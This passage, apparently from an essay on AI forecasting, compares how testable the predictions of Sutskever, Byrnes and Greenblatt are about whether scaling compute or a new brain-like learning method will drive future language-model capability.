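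Sutskever's forecast is easier to test. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it will have risen a hundredfold by about the end of 2028. If models can then do whole jobs that they could not do in 2025, and no new method of learning was needed, he will have been wrong. Byrnes predicts, for example, that language models will never, without human help, plan, found and run a company that earns a billion dollars a year. One of his readers objected that very few people could do that either. A model that did it would refute Byrnes, but continued failure would be only weak evidence that he is right.

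His theory is hardest to test in advance, because it predicts that the decisive work will look unimportant until the end. But Greenblatt's view predicts an earlier sign, a brain-like method that only partly works but makes language models somewhat better. If that happens, both sides will probably claim it as support, one calling it the missing insight and the other calling it one more improvement to the existing design.
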